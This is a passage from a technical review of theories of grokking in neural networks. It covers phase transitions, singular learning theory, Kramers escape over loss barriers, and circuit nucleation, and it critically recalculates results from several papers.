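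In numerical solutions of the theory's equations for $P = 401$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the mixed phase begins as the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Across this phase, $a$ falls from 1 to 0.7, a 30% reduction in error. The theory is linked to real training by its specialized neurons, which have the same cosine-shaped weights that Gromov found in his trained networks.

The error changes continuously in this transition. While the minima are level, $u a^2$ must stay fixed, and since $u$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^4$, $a$ must fall in proportion to $\sigma^2$. This rough argument gives a drop of 23%, close to the 30% in the numerical solution. A plot of error against noise therefore has a kink at each end of the mixed phase and a steady slope between them. The theory does not predict accuracy, because the average output is a scaled-down copy of the correct answer and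 its largest entry is right however small the scale.

### No clock and no test set

Since the theory describes only networks that have finished training, it cannot follow grokking through a single run.

The theory also has no gap between training and test performance. To make the equations solvable, it replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs. In the paper's words, this approximation "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking". In the modular task, the training set is the complete table of $P^2$ pairs, which leaves no pairs to test on. Neither the unspecialized nor the specialized phase is therefore a memorizing state. The theory describes when a network learns features, so it applies to grokking only if delayed generalization is delayed feature learning.

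An additional experiment supports that idea. They trained networks for 7 million epochs on only 600 examples, with a larger cubic part in the teacher ($\epsilon = -1.2$), and this time crossed the transition by changing the width $N$. At $N = 2{,}800$ the overlaps stayed around zero. At $N = 1{,}400$ two new minima had appeared in the measured action, and at $N = 700$ these were deeper. In the narrowest networks, the test loss also stayed flat or even rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply, the familiar pattern. Narrow networks' predictions of the cubic part on test data kept improving after their progress on the training data had slowed.

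So the networks with a specialized equilibrium were also the ones that generalized late. This is the best evidence connecting the equilibrium transition to delayed generalization during training, but it covers only one task and three widths. Rubin and colleagues also give no formula for the delay. The hump between the minima suggests that a neuron must cross a barrier to specialize, which would make the delay longer in higher dimensions. But Zhang and colleagues looked for an entropy barrier in a different setting and found none.

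### Degeneracy and the amount of data

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a more general equilibrium account. It also starts from the Bayesian posterior but does not need a solvable model of the neurons. It compares regions of weight space by their loss and their degeneracy, meaning how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss.

Let $V(\delta)$ be the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within $\delta$ of the lowest value. For small $\delta$, and leaving out logarithmic corrections, it follows a power law,

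$$V(\delta) \propto \delta^{\,c},$$

and the exponent $c$ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight in a quadratic valley, the allowed range has a width proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, so $c = 1/2$. Every further weight that the loss pins down in this way adds another half, while a direction along which the loss stays constant adds nothing. Neural networks have many such directions, so their coefficients are usually below half the number of weights.

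This explains the formula $nL + c\log n$ for the free energy. With $n$ examples, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-nL}$, so settings with an excess loss much above $1/n$ are improbable. The volume of the remaining settings is proportional to $n^{-c}$, and its negative logarithm gives the $c\log n$ term. In thermodynamic terms, the temperature is $T = 1/n$ and the entropy is $-c\log n$, so collecting more data lowers the temperature.

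### Pentagons and hexagons

The toy network of Chen and colleagues, which squeezes six features into two dimensions, allows an exact test. The hexagon's coefficient is 1.5 higher than the pentagon's because it pins down three numbers that the pentagon leaves free, two weights and a bias. Its loss is lower by 0.02055. The prior also favours small weights, which costs the hexagon a further 2.75. The two free energies are equal when

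$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\ln n + 2.75 ,$$

which gives $n = 601$. Without the prior's contribution the answer would be about 445, so the constant terms that asymptotic formulas often drop are not negligible here.

Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior numerically, using ten random datasets for each $n$. The samples switched from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. The formula holds only as $n$ goes to infinity, so this is a good result for the equilibrium theory.

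SGD did not make the same switch, which is the Bayesian transition that Chen and colleagues tested most directly. They trained on 1,000 examples, where the free-energy formula favours the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to 1. One set of runs started with the features near a square arrangement, and another set of 400 started from samples of the posterior for 100 examples. Some runs reached the pentagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw one go on to the hexagon. They suggest that this step may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment, for instance because a high barrier separates the two arrangements. SGD's effective temperature also need not equal the posterior's $1/n$, so the odds for SGD may differ.

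The match looks better in the opposite direction, from SGD transitions to Bayesian ones. They list eight different transitions that occurred during SGD, most of them between variants of the square. For six of these, the free-energy curves suggest a Bayesian transition between the same two states at some number of examples. For example, the curves for one variant of the square and the pentagon are predicted to cross at about 380 examples. The other two are inconclusive because their predicted crossings come at so few examples that the formula is unreliable.

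Six out of eight is weaker support than it sounds. If the constant terms are small, any step that lowers the loss and raises the coefficient has a crossing at some value of $n$. Finding a crossing therefore shows little more than that SGD moved towards lower loss and higher complexity. An SGD run also uses a fixed amount of data, so a match can only mean that the same two states appear in the same order.

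### Memorizing and generalizing basins

Grokking seems to go the other way. The training loss is already close to zero during the plateau, and the network ends up simpler. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, treat it as a choice between two basins that fit the training data about equally well. (A later version has the title *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.) With equal losses, the difference in free energy is

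$$F_{\text{mem}} - F_{\text{gen}} \approx (c_{\text{mem}} - c_{\text{gen}})\log n .$$

If the memorizing basin's coefficient is higher by 10, then 1,000 examples favour the generalizing basin by $10^{30}$ to 1, ignoring constant terms. This preference grows steadily with $n$. It could reverse at some critical amount of data only if the constant terms favoured memorizing.

The argument works only if the generalizing basin has the lower coefficient. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the coefficient in a network like Gromov's, with $K$ hidden neurons, trained on addition modulo a prime $p$. For a lazy solution, which leaves the hidden weights at their random starting values, the coefficient is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}pK$ for the widths they focus on. For a solution that has learned features, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(3p-1)$ per active neuron.

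These formulas do not settle which solution has the lower coefficient. With $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, as in one of their runs, the lazy coefficient lies between about 2,800 and 27,100. The feature-learning coefficient is 79 per active neuron, so it is lower only if at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons are active, and that limit could be as low as 35. Their experiments give no sign that most neurons in wide networks are inactive. The final coefficient rose in proportion to the width, although networks of every width generalized.

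The comparison has two other problems. The lazy formula counts only the output weights, because it holds the hidden weights fixed, while the feature-learning formula counts both layers. The derivation also assumes that the lazy solution fits the entire addition table, including the test pairs, so it is not really a memorizing solution.

The evidence for the ranking is therefore empirical. Cullen and colleagues estimated the coefficient during training by letting the weights move randomly near their current values and measuring the average rise in training loss. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as the validation loss fell, even though the estimate used only training data. The pattern held across a range of primes, network widths, learning rates and weight-decay strengths. The trend within a run is informative, but the absolute values mean little because changing the sampling settings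 shifted them by orders of magnitude.

The equilibrium account predicts a falling coefficient, but we would expect the same from any process that ends in a simpler network, including slow deterministic drift. The fall therefore doesn't show that free energy drives the change. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory ranks basins and does not analyse the dynamics of SGD.

They do offer an explanation for one feature of the dynamics, the effect of the learning rate. They measure severity as the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over the whole run, and count only runs that eventually generalize. Severity and the peak of the estimated coefficient both fell as the learning rate rose. They infer that large steps take the network past sharp basins and straight into degenerate ones. But a larger learning rate also speeds up training in general, and a run that went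 through the same stages twice as fast would have half the severity even if it visited the same basins.

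## Escape from a metastable state by noise

If a barrier separates the memorizing state from the generalizing one, and training noise acts like heat, a formula from physics gives the expected time to cross the barrier. The exponential part of the formula is the Arrhenius law, which chemists use to relate reaction rates to temperature. Hendrik Kramers worked out the constant in front of the exponential in 1940, and Ersoy and Wiesner apply the result to grokking.

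### The Kramers–Arrhenius law

Suppose a single weight $x$ has a loss $L(x)$ with two valleys. The left valley has its minimum at $a$, and the hump between them peaks at $b$. The weight follows Langevin dynamics at temperature $T$, and the barrier $\Delta L = L(b) - L(a)$ is several times larger than $T$.

Imagine many copies of this system, all released in the left valley. Crossings are rare, so the copies first settle into a local equilibrium there. The loss is roughly quadratic near the bottom, so their density is a Gaussian with peak height

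$$p(a) = \sqrt{\frac{L''(a)}{2\pi T}} .$$

Copies then leak slowly over the hump. The slope of the loss contributes one part of this flow and diffusion the other, and the two combine into a single derivative:

$$J = -L'(x)\,p - T\,p' = -T\,e^{-L/T}\,\frac{d}{dx}\Big(e^{L/T}p\Big).$$

Because the leak is slow, $J$ is nearly the same everywhere between $a$ and some point $c$ in the right valley. Suppose we take each copy out when it reaches $c$, so that $p(c) = 0$. Multiplying by $e^{L/T}$ and integrating from $a$ to $c$ gives

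$$J\int_a^c e^{L(x)/T}\,dx = T\,e^{L(a)/T}\,p(a).$$

Almost all of the integral comes from the top of the hump, where the integrand is again a Gaussian, and it equals about $e^{L(b)/T}\sqrt{2\pi T/|L''(b)|}$. The mean wait is $\tau = 1/J$, so

$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{L''(a)\,|L''(b)|}}\;e^{\Delta L/T}.$$

The exponential appears because, in equilibrium, a copy is $e^{-\Delta L/T}$ times as likely to be at the top of the hump as at the bottom of the valley. The prefactor depends only on the curvatures of the valley and the hump. A tightly curved valley shortens the wait by making escape attempts more frequent, and a sharp hump shortens it by making the weight fall off sooner.

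For example, the loss $\tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ has valleys at $\pm 1$, a barrier of 0.25 and a prefactor of 4.44.

| Temperature | Barrier divided by temperature | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 54 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 660 |
| 0.025 | 10 | 98,000 |
| 0.0125 | 20 | 2.2 billion |

With many weights, the lowest route between the valleys runs over a saddle, a point that is a maximum along the route and a minimum in all other directions. The mathematician Nils Berglund reviews this case. As Berglund (2011) explains in *Kramers' law*, the wait becomes

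$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{|\mu|}\sqrt{\frac{|\det H_b|}{\det H_a}}\;e^{\Delta L/T},$$

where $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the matrices of second derivatives at the minimum and at the saddle, and $\mu$ is the saddle's one negative curvature. A broad mountain pass, with small curvatures in the sideways directions, makes $\det H_b$ small and shortens the wait.

The law also predicts how waits vary between runs. A system that fails to cross falls back and soon forgets the attempt, so its chance of crossing in the next stretch of time does not depend on how long it has already waited. Repeated independent attempts with a small chance of success give an exponential distribution:

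$$P(\text{wait} > s\,\tau) = e^{-s}.$$

The standard deviation of the waiting time then equals its mean. About 10% of runs escape within a tenth of the mean wait, and 5% take more than three times the mean. The crossing is quick, so each run shows a long flat stretch of random length and then a jump, which at least superficially resembles grokking.

To apply the law to SGD, put in the effective temperature $T = \eta\sigma^2/2B$. The wait $\tau$ is in units of $\eta$ per step, so the number of steps is

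$$k = \frac{\tau}{\eta} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta\,\sigma^2}\Big).$$

A smaller learning rate therefore lengthens the wait twice over. It cools the system, and it also makes each step cover less ground.

### A linear network with built-in traps

Ersoy and Wiesner use a deep linear network with 170 weights. It has no nonlinearities, so its three weight matrices multiply into a single matrix. In the data, the input predicts the output along two independent directions, called features, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.8. The rank of the product matrix equals the number of features the network has learned, so there are states of rank 0, 1 and 2.

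The traps come from L2 regularization, which is equivalent to weight decay under plain SGD. Ersoy and Wiesner started with a network that had learned both features without any penalty, then raised $\lambda$ in small steps. The network lost the weaker feature at about $\lambda = 0.36$ and the stronger one at about 0.42. They then took networks from just above each threshold and continued training at $\lambda = 0.32$. This tests for hysteresis, in which a network's state depends on its history as well as the current $\lambda$. Without hysteresis, the networks would relearn the features at once.

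All three kinds of run used a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 64 from 512 examples, or eight steps per epoch. The network took about 5,500 epochs to reach rank 2 from the rank-1 checkpoint (the metastable start mentioned earlier), compared with about 10 from random weights. From the rank-0 checkpoint, it took more than 7,000 epochs to learn the first feature and more than 10,000 to learn both.

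The starting point clearly matters, but whether noise carried the network over a barrier is harder to establish.

### The height of the barrier

The two features separate in the loss, so the barrier is a problem in one variable. Let $q$ be a feature's strength in the data and $m$ its strength in the network. Each of the three layers must contribute $m^{1/3}$, so the loss is

$$L(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}(m-q)^2 + \tfrac{3\lambda}{2}\,m^{2/3}.$$

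(Ersoy and Wiesner's first statement of the loss lacks the factor 3, but their stationarity condition and their barrier formula both require it.)

For small $m$, the penalty grows much faster than the benefit. With $q = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.32$, learning the feature at strength $m = 0.001$ reduces the error by 0.0008 but adds 0.0048 to the regularization penalty. The total loss must therefore rise before it can fall. A network with only two weight matrices has no such barrier, because its penalty is proportional to $m$.

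Setting the derivative to zero gives the stationarity condition

$$m - q + \lambda\,m^{-1/3} = 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda = (q-m)\,m^{1/3}.$$

The right-hand side rises from zero, peaks at $m = q/4$ and falls again. Below the peak value of $\lambda$ there are two solutions: the smaller is the saddle and the larger is the bottom of the valley where the network has learned the feature. At the peak they merge, which gives the critical strength

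$$\lambda_c = 3\,(q/4)^{4/3} = 0.351 .$$

Above this value the learned state does not exist at all. To compare the two states below it, substitute the stationarity condition back into the loss. The height of any stationary point above the unlearned state at $m = 0$ simplifies to

$$L(m) - L(0) = m\,\Big(\frac{q}{2} - m\Big).$$

This is zero at $m = q/2$, so the two states have equal loss at

$$\lambda^* = (q/2)^{4/3} = 0.295 .$$

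Both thresholds agree with the general formulas in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026), the companion paper that works out the theory of these networks. At $\lambda = 0.32$, the stationarity condition has solutions at $m = 0.0925$ (the saddle) and $m = 0.343$ (the learned state). The barrier is $0.0925 \times (0.4 - 0.0925) = 0.0285$.

| Quantity for the weaker feature | Ersoy and Wiesner | Recalculated from their formulas |
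|---|---|---|
| Critical strength | 0.36 (measured) | 0.351 |
| Equal-loss strength | below the critical strength | 0.295 |
| Saddle at 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.0925 |
| Barrier at 0.32 | 0.003 | 0.0285 |
| Learned state at 0.32 | favoured | 0.0196 above the unlearned state |

The critical strength is close to the measured one, but the saddle and the barrier are not close to the published values. A strength of 0.41 solves the stationarity condition at $\lambda = 0.29$, but it is the bottom of the learned valley, not the saddle. Dropping the factor 3 from the penalty doesn't reproduce the published barrier either, since it would give a barrier of 0.001.

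The last row matters most. Ersoy and Wiesner conclude that rank 2 is the global minimum at a strength of 0.32 because this is below the critical strength. But the critical strength is only where the learned state starts to exist, and they note that the equal-loss point is lower. In a three-layer network, the equal-loss point is always 84% of the critical strength, so even with their measured threshold of 0.36, it is 0.302 for the weaker feature. For the stronger feature it is 0.345, so at 0.32 the network should keep the stronger feature and drop the weaker one. By this calculation, the favoured state is rank 1, which is where the 5,500-epoch run began.

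In that case the run went from the favoured state into a metastable one. Noise can cause this, but the barrier back is only 0.009, less than a third of the barrier out, so the network should soon have returned. (For small regularization and learning rates, Wang and Jacot (2023) proved in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* that SGD can jump only to lower ranks.) Either the one-variable formula omits something about these networks, or the runs used a different regularization strength. The plot's caption gives $\lambda = 0.03$, while the text gives 0.32. At 0.03, rank 2 would be the favoured state by a wide margin, but the barrier would be only about 0.00002.

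### The Arrhenius fit

The main evidence for noise-driven escape is a sweep over learning rates. Ersoy and Wiesner started from the rank-1 trap at $\lambda = 0.32$, kept the batch size $B$ at 64 and measured the average escape time over 50 random seeds at each of five learning rates $\eta$ from 0.0005 to 0.005. The logarithm of the average escape time was nearly linear in $B/\eta$, with $R^2 = 0.991$. The slope gave an effective barrier of $0.15 \pm 0.05$.

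The fit is good, but it is weaker evidence for escape by noise than it appears, because the batch size never changed and an effect of noise therefore can't be distinguished from an effect of step size. Any process that moves at a fixed speed per unit of $\eta k$ takes ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate, with or without a barrier. If the waits were proportional to $1/\eta$, a straight-line fit of their logarithm against $B/\eta$ at these five learning rates would still have an $R^2$ of 0.91. Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate would separate the two explanations, because a larger batch lengthens the wait exponentially if noise drives the escape and should make little difference if it doesn't.

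Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate, yet they say that the choice of time unit leaves the barrier unchanged because the learning rate is fixed within each sweep. Converting epochs to steps does not affect the slope, but converting steps to Langevin time requires multiplying by $\eta$, and omitting that factor makes the slope too steep.

Even if the logarithm of the escape time were perfectly linear in $B/\eta$, this would not single out Kramers' law. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (Mori, Ziyin and colleagues, 2021) predicts the same linear relationship, but with a slope that depends on the ratio of the losses at the saddle and the minimum instead of their difference. Ersoy and Wiesner reply that this correction leaves the Arrhenius relationship linear. That is true, but it also means that the linear fit can't distinguish the two theories.

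Ersoy and Wiesner note that escape times vary across seeds, but they fit only the averages. The spread of the escape times would have been a more specific test. If the times are exponentially distributed, their standard deviation should be close to their mean, which is easy to check with 50 seeds per learning rate.

The sweep is also hard to reconcile with the 5,500-epoch run. According to the text, both began in the same trap with the same regularization and batch size, but the learning rates in the sweep were 16 to 160 times lower. If the barrier only equaled the temperature at a learning rate of 0.08, it would be 160 times the temperature at 0.0005, and the wait would be about $10^{69}$ times longer. For the barrier to lengthen the wait only 1,000-fold over this range, it would have to be about 4% of the temperature at 0.08, which is too low to trap the network. At the stated settings,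 then, the two results can't both be thermal escapes over the same barrier.

### Why the fitted barrier is so high

The fitted barrier of 0.15 is 50 times the published path barrier of 0.003. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the other 169 directions in weight space. They argue that the metastable minimum is narrow in most of these directions and the saddle is broad, which adds an entropic contribution to the effective barrier.

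The many-weight version of Kramers' law does not support this explanation. A saddle broader than the minimum shortens the wait before escape because there are more ways across it. Ersoy and Wiesner's correction has the opposite sign to the one implied by the escape formula they start from. The curvatures are also in the prefactor, so they move the fitted line up or down without changing its slope, which is the source of the 0.15.

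The recalculated barrier of 0.0285 narrows the gap to a factor of about five. The missing factor of $\eta$ and the temperature scale could each explain part of the remaining gap. Ersoy and Wiesner set the temperature scale from the trace of the gradient covariance, which is the noise summed over all directions. The formula needs the variance in one direction, so using the sum could overstate both the temperature and the barrier by a factor of up to 170.

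### A run with sparse data

In the runs described so far, training and test error fell together. To produce the gap between them that defines grokking, Ersoy and Wiesner trained another network on only 25 examples, with $\lambda = 0.0025$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The network started in the rank-1 state, and training error soon reached a plateau, while test error levelled off at a higher value. After about 1,500 epochs the network learned the second feature, and test error dropped sharply to just above training error.

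The run that looks most like grokking probably had no minibatch noise, and full-batch gradient descent cannot leave a local minimum. The batch size was 64 and there were 25 training examples, so every batch contained the whole training set unless the program drew examples with replacement.

It can, however, leave a starting point just outside one. If each layer holds the weak feature at strength $r = m^{1/3}$, then without noise and for small $r$,

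$$\frac{dr}{dt} = q\,r^2 - \lambda\,r .$$

The feature dies out if $r$ starts below $\lambda/q$, about 0.003 here, and otherwise grows, very slowly at first. From $r = 0.01$, it takes about 1,400 steps to pass the threshold that Ersoy and Wiesner used to detect escape. With one step per epoch, that is roughly the length of the plateau they saw. The starting value of 0.01 is illustrative, and the feature's strength in a sample of 25 could differ a good deal from 0.8. Still, a plateau of this length followed by a sudden drop can occur without noise or crossing a barrier.

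### Trapping without memorizing

None of these networks memorized its training data. A linear network cannot fit 25 noisy examples exactly, so its training error stayed well above zero on the plateau and fell further when the second feature appeared. In Nanda and colleagues' run, by contrast, training accuracy was 100% throughout the plateau. Ersoy and Wiesner produced a delay in learning a feature, during which the network performed poorly on the training data and worse on the test data.

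Ersoy and Wiesner see this as a strength because they think memorization is not necessary for grokking. In the conference abstract, they report reproducing the delays "without invoking memorization or generalization as concepts". In a task with many features, a network could reduce its training error by learning some of them while stuck on others, which would look like memorization from outside. They also suggest that the word "grokking" may cover several mechanisms. That may well be right, but it weakens the title's claim that escape from metastable states explains grokking. The experiment shows that a trapped network can produce a similar curve, but not that a network that has memorized its training data is trapped. Ersoy and Wiesner put their network in the trap themselves, and the randomly initialized network never fell into one.

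In earlier work, nonlinear networks also jumped between accuracy levels as regularization changed. This supports the idea of separate states, but it is not a measurement of escape times. Ladewig and colleagues found sudden jumps in rank at strong regularization in a sigmoid network trained on handwritten digits. Below about $\lambda = 0.02$, individual features no longer appeared suddenly, and they write that a linear description fails there.

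### Predictions about stages, depth and regularization

Ersoy and Wiesner predict that a task with several features should grok in stages, up to one per feature. Their rank-0 run did this with two features, but nobody has yet checked it in a standard grokking task. They also predict that the logarithm of the delay should be proportional to $B/\eta$, which still needs a test that varies $B$.

The third prediction is that deeper networks should have higher barriers and longer delays. The reason given is that the critical strength falls with depth while the equal-loss strength stays finite. Ladewig and colleagues' formulas show the reverse. For $q = 0.8$, the critical strength approaches 0.16 in very deep networks, and the equal-loss strength goes to zero. The prediction still holds, at least for the barrier. At $\lambda = 0.1$, where the learned state has the lower loss at both depths, the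 barrier is 0.0008 with three layers and 0.0126 with four.

The same formula also implies that stronger regularization should lengthen the wait before escape, though they don't list this among their predictions. In the three-layer network, doubling $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the barrier about eightfold, to 0.0064. The grokking runs in *Feature Lottery?* (2026) showed the opposite, with escape after 8,900 steps at a weight decay of 1.0 and after about 147,000 steps at 0.1.

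## Nucleation driven by data instead of temperature

Dong, an independent researcher, attributes the wait before a sudden improvement to a rare coincidence instead of a thermal escape. If a circuit (a group of network components that together carry out a computation) is useless until every part is in place, training cannot build it piece by piece, and the last parts have to come together in a single attempt.

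### No partial credit

In sparse parity, a well-studied task, partial solutions provably predict the label no better than guessing. Each input is a list of $n$ random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct label is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to discover which $k$. Suppose the label is $y = x_1x_2x_3$. Knowing only $x_1$ and $x_2$ doesn't help predict $y$, because $x_3$ is equally likely to be either sign.

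To see what this does to the gradient, take the predictor $f = a\,x_1 + b\,x_1x_2 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$. The three terms are uncorrelated, so the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = a^2 + b^2 + (1-c)^2 .$$

At $a=b=c=0$, the gradient with respect to $a$ and $b$ is zero, and moving either of them raises the loss. Only learning the complete product lowers it. If the label were $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, the error would be $(1-a)^2+(1-b)^2+(1-c)^2$, and learning each term would reduce it.

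Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, found that with $d$ inputs, SGD needs about $d$ steps to learn a "staircase" like the second label, but about $d^{k-1}$ to learn a pure product of $k$ inputs. For 100 inputs, a product of four takes on the order of a million steps. Adding the product of two of those four inputs to the label reduces the number of steps to the order of a hundred. They proved this for a restricted class of functions and training procedures, and conjecture that it holds more widely.

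A real network has no single weight like $c$ and must assemble the product from parts. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, analyse a simple network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each reading its own share of the inputs. With $k=3$, let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the weights on the three relevant inputs. For a loss that rewards agreement with the label, the average gradient moves them according to

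$$\dot u = vw, \qquad \dot v = uw, \qquad \dot w = uv .$$

If $u=1$ and the other two weights are zero, none of the weights change, so one correct part doesn't help the network learn the next. If two of the weights are 1, the third grows at full speed. More generally, if $m$ parts are missing and all start at the same small strength $s$, while the finished parts stay at 1, then $\dot s = s^{m-1}$.

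| Missing parts | Time to grow from 0.01 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 99 |
| 4 | 5,000 |

With three parts missing, $s$ rises only from 0.01 to 0.1 in the first 90 of the 99 time units. The result is a long plateau followed by a sudden rise, and the plateau lengthens steeply as the number of missing parts increases, although there is no noise or barrier.

### Hidden progress and the search phase

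Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network to compute the parity of up to four of 30 inputs. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in every setting reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps, usually after a long period without visible progress. They then asked whether SGD was searching at random.

Random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but a million trials produced no such runs. Runs with the same starting weights but different random batches had similar loss curves, so most of the variation in timing came from the initialization. Widening the network also gave diminishing returns, whereas random search would speed up in proportion to the number of neurons.

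Their explanation is that the gradient contains a weak signal from the start. In an example with five inputs, two of them relevant, a neuron has weight 1 on every input and is active when their sum is positive. Under the same kind of loss, the average gradient raises the weights on the relevant inputs by 0.1875 per unit of learning rate and lowers the others by 0.0625. This is consistent with the zero gradient above, because the neuron already has nonzero weights on both relevant inputs. For larger problems the difference shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples, or 27,000 for $n=30$ and $k=4$.

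Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analyse the plateau for a network that must find one direction in $N$ dimensions, using a fresh example at every step. Let $m$ be the overlap between the current weights and the correct direction. At a random start it is only about $1/\sqrt N$, and near zero it changes by

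$$m_{t+1} \approx m_t + \frac{\delta}{N}\,a\,m_t^{\,k-1} + \text{noise},$$

where $\delta$ sets the step size and $a$ is a constant. The number $k$ is the information exponent, the order of the first term in the expansion of the loss around $m=0$ that is not zero. Leaving this search phase takes about $N$ examples if $k=1$, slightly more if $k=2$, and about $N^{k-1}$ if $k\ge 3$. The descent that follows takes only about $N$.

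A small change to the task can change the exponent. The target $x^3$ has exponent 1 because it is correlated with $x$. Subtracting $3x$ removes that correlation and raises the exponent to 3. For $N=3{,}000$, this increases the number of examples needed from thousands to around nine million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Noise is mainly a nuisance in this analysis. Random errors accumulate as $\delta\sqrt t/N$ after $t$ steps, and the step size must be small enough to keep them from overwhelming the initial overlap. Even then, they make the search time vary from run to run.

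These single-pass results don't apply directly to grokking experiments, which reuse a small training set. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using each batch twice is enough to beat the single-pass limits for many functions. Parity is still a relevant task, because Barak and colleagues found grokking when they trained on small parity datasets with weight decay.

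### Dong's rate equation

Dong combines the coincidence argument with nucleation theory. The rate at which a circuit forms is

$$J = N\,\nu\,\sigma(c)\,e^{-\beta K} - D .$$

$N$ is now the number of sites where the circuit could still form. In a transformer, these are mainly uncommitted attention heads, which select the earlier words or symbols to draw information from. $\nu$ is the attempt frequency. The drive $\sigma(c)$ depends on $c$, the share of relevant material in the training data, and is zero when $c$ is below a minimum value. $K$ is the number of parts that must line up, $\beta$ is the penalty for each part, and $D$ is the rate at which training breaks the circuit down.

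The exponential comes from multiplying probabilities. If each part aligns in one attempt out of ten, independently of the others, three parts all align in one attempt out of 1,000. If training could find and keep them one at a time, about 30 attempts would be enough.

To treat formation as escape from a metastable state, Dong also has to assume mixing, meaning that the network explores its unformed state so quickly that its starting point no longer matters. Dong acknowledges that nobody has proved this for transformers trained with SGD. Even without this assumption, the parity theorems support the claim that difficulty rises steeply with $K$, but as the table shows, such a rise does not require random nucleation.

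### Waiting times

Random nucleation and steady amplification predict different amounts of variation between runs. Dong trained small transformers to predict a symbol equal to the sum, modulo 64, of $K$ earlier symbols, with 60 random seeds per setting. The standard deviation of the waiting times divided by their mean is $1/\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the shape parameter, so a memoryless wait has $\kappa=1$. In the easiest setting $\kappa$ was about 220, which means the standard deviation was only 7% of the mean. In the two hardest settings $\kappa$ was 1.2 and 1.3.

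The change is real evidence for chance events, although the value of 220 is not quite comparable with the low values. It uses the full waiting times, while the low values leave out a fixed initial period, which makes the remaining times look more random. Different initializations could also contribute to the spread, as they did in Barak and colleagues' runs, but they are unlikely to be the only cause. Dong's best evidence against that explanation is an earlier result in which $\kappa$ was about 80 with full-batch training and approached 1 with minibatch noise.

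In the hard settings, the formation rate also rose roughly in proportion to the number of attention heads, as expected if each head is a separate nucleation site. In the easy settings, the number of heads made almost no difference to the rate.

The part counts in this task turned out to be wrong. When the rule applies at two neighbouring positions, subtracting one sum from the other gives

$$s_t = 2s_{t-1} - s_{t-K-1},$$

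which needs only two earlier symbols whatever $K$ is. Tests at positions where this shortcut fails showed that networks learned the true sum for $K=2$ but the shortcut for every larger $K$. Median formation times for $K=2$ to 6 were 300, 1,738, 1,175, 938 and 962 steps, with no steady climb. Dong withdrew the measurements for $K\ge3$ as estimates of the barrier, along with the resulting cost per part, $\beta=1.75$. The waiting-time shapes stand, but without a known number of parts. A parity task that rules out the shortcut gave a lower bound instead: one additional part multiplied the wait by at least 11.

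### Missing parts

The most distinctive result, also from the parity task, was that the time needed to complete a circuit depended on how many of its parts were missing and hardly at all on its size. Dong trained networks until they had built some of a circuit's parts, then measured how long they took to complete it. With three parts missing, the median waits were 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps for circuits of three, four and five parts. Each median comes from only 8 to 16 seeds, and the three confidence intervals overlap from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so the experiment could have missed fairly large differences.

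This is good evidence against partial credit, but it does not favour nucleation over steady amplification. In the noiseless product network, finished parts stay at 1 and drop out of the equation, so a five-part circuit missing three parts also takes exactly as long to complete as a three-part circuit missing all three.

Dong looked for the same all-or-nothing structure in Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints. Across 32 combinations of model, checkpoint and capability, disabling one part of a circuit left a median of 17% of the capability, while disabling another head at random left 100%. Partial credit would predict 50–83%. The comparison is partly circular, since Dong counted a component as a part only if disabling it destroyed the capability. It also tests finished circuits, which may need every part even if training rewarded each one as it formed.

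Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, provide more direct evidence that several heads matter jointly. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from a Pythia checkpoint just after a capability appeared and imposed them on the preceding checkpoint. This recovered most of the capability, and using more heads recovered more.

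### Is any of the native noise a temperature?

Dong tested whether six ordinary features of training could act as heat: minibatch noise, learning rate, batch size, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), weight decay, and combinations of these with time rescaled. None met the requirement of supplying noise of equal strength in every direction and at every weight setting. The strength of minibatch noise differed by a factor of 2.5 between the plateau and the finished circuit, and that of dropout noise by a factor of 72. After correction for the faster pace of training, raising the learning rate made circuit formation steadily worse, by a factor of 60 overall.

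The criterion is strict, and weight decay was bound to fail it because weight decay is not a source of noise. The learning-rate result is more informative, since thermal noise should have helped. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) likewise reports that more minibatch noise slowed a network's exit from a plateau.

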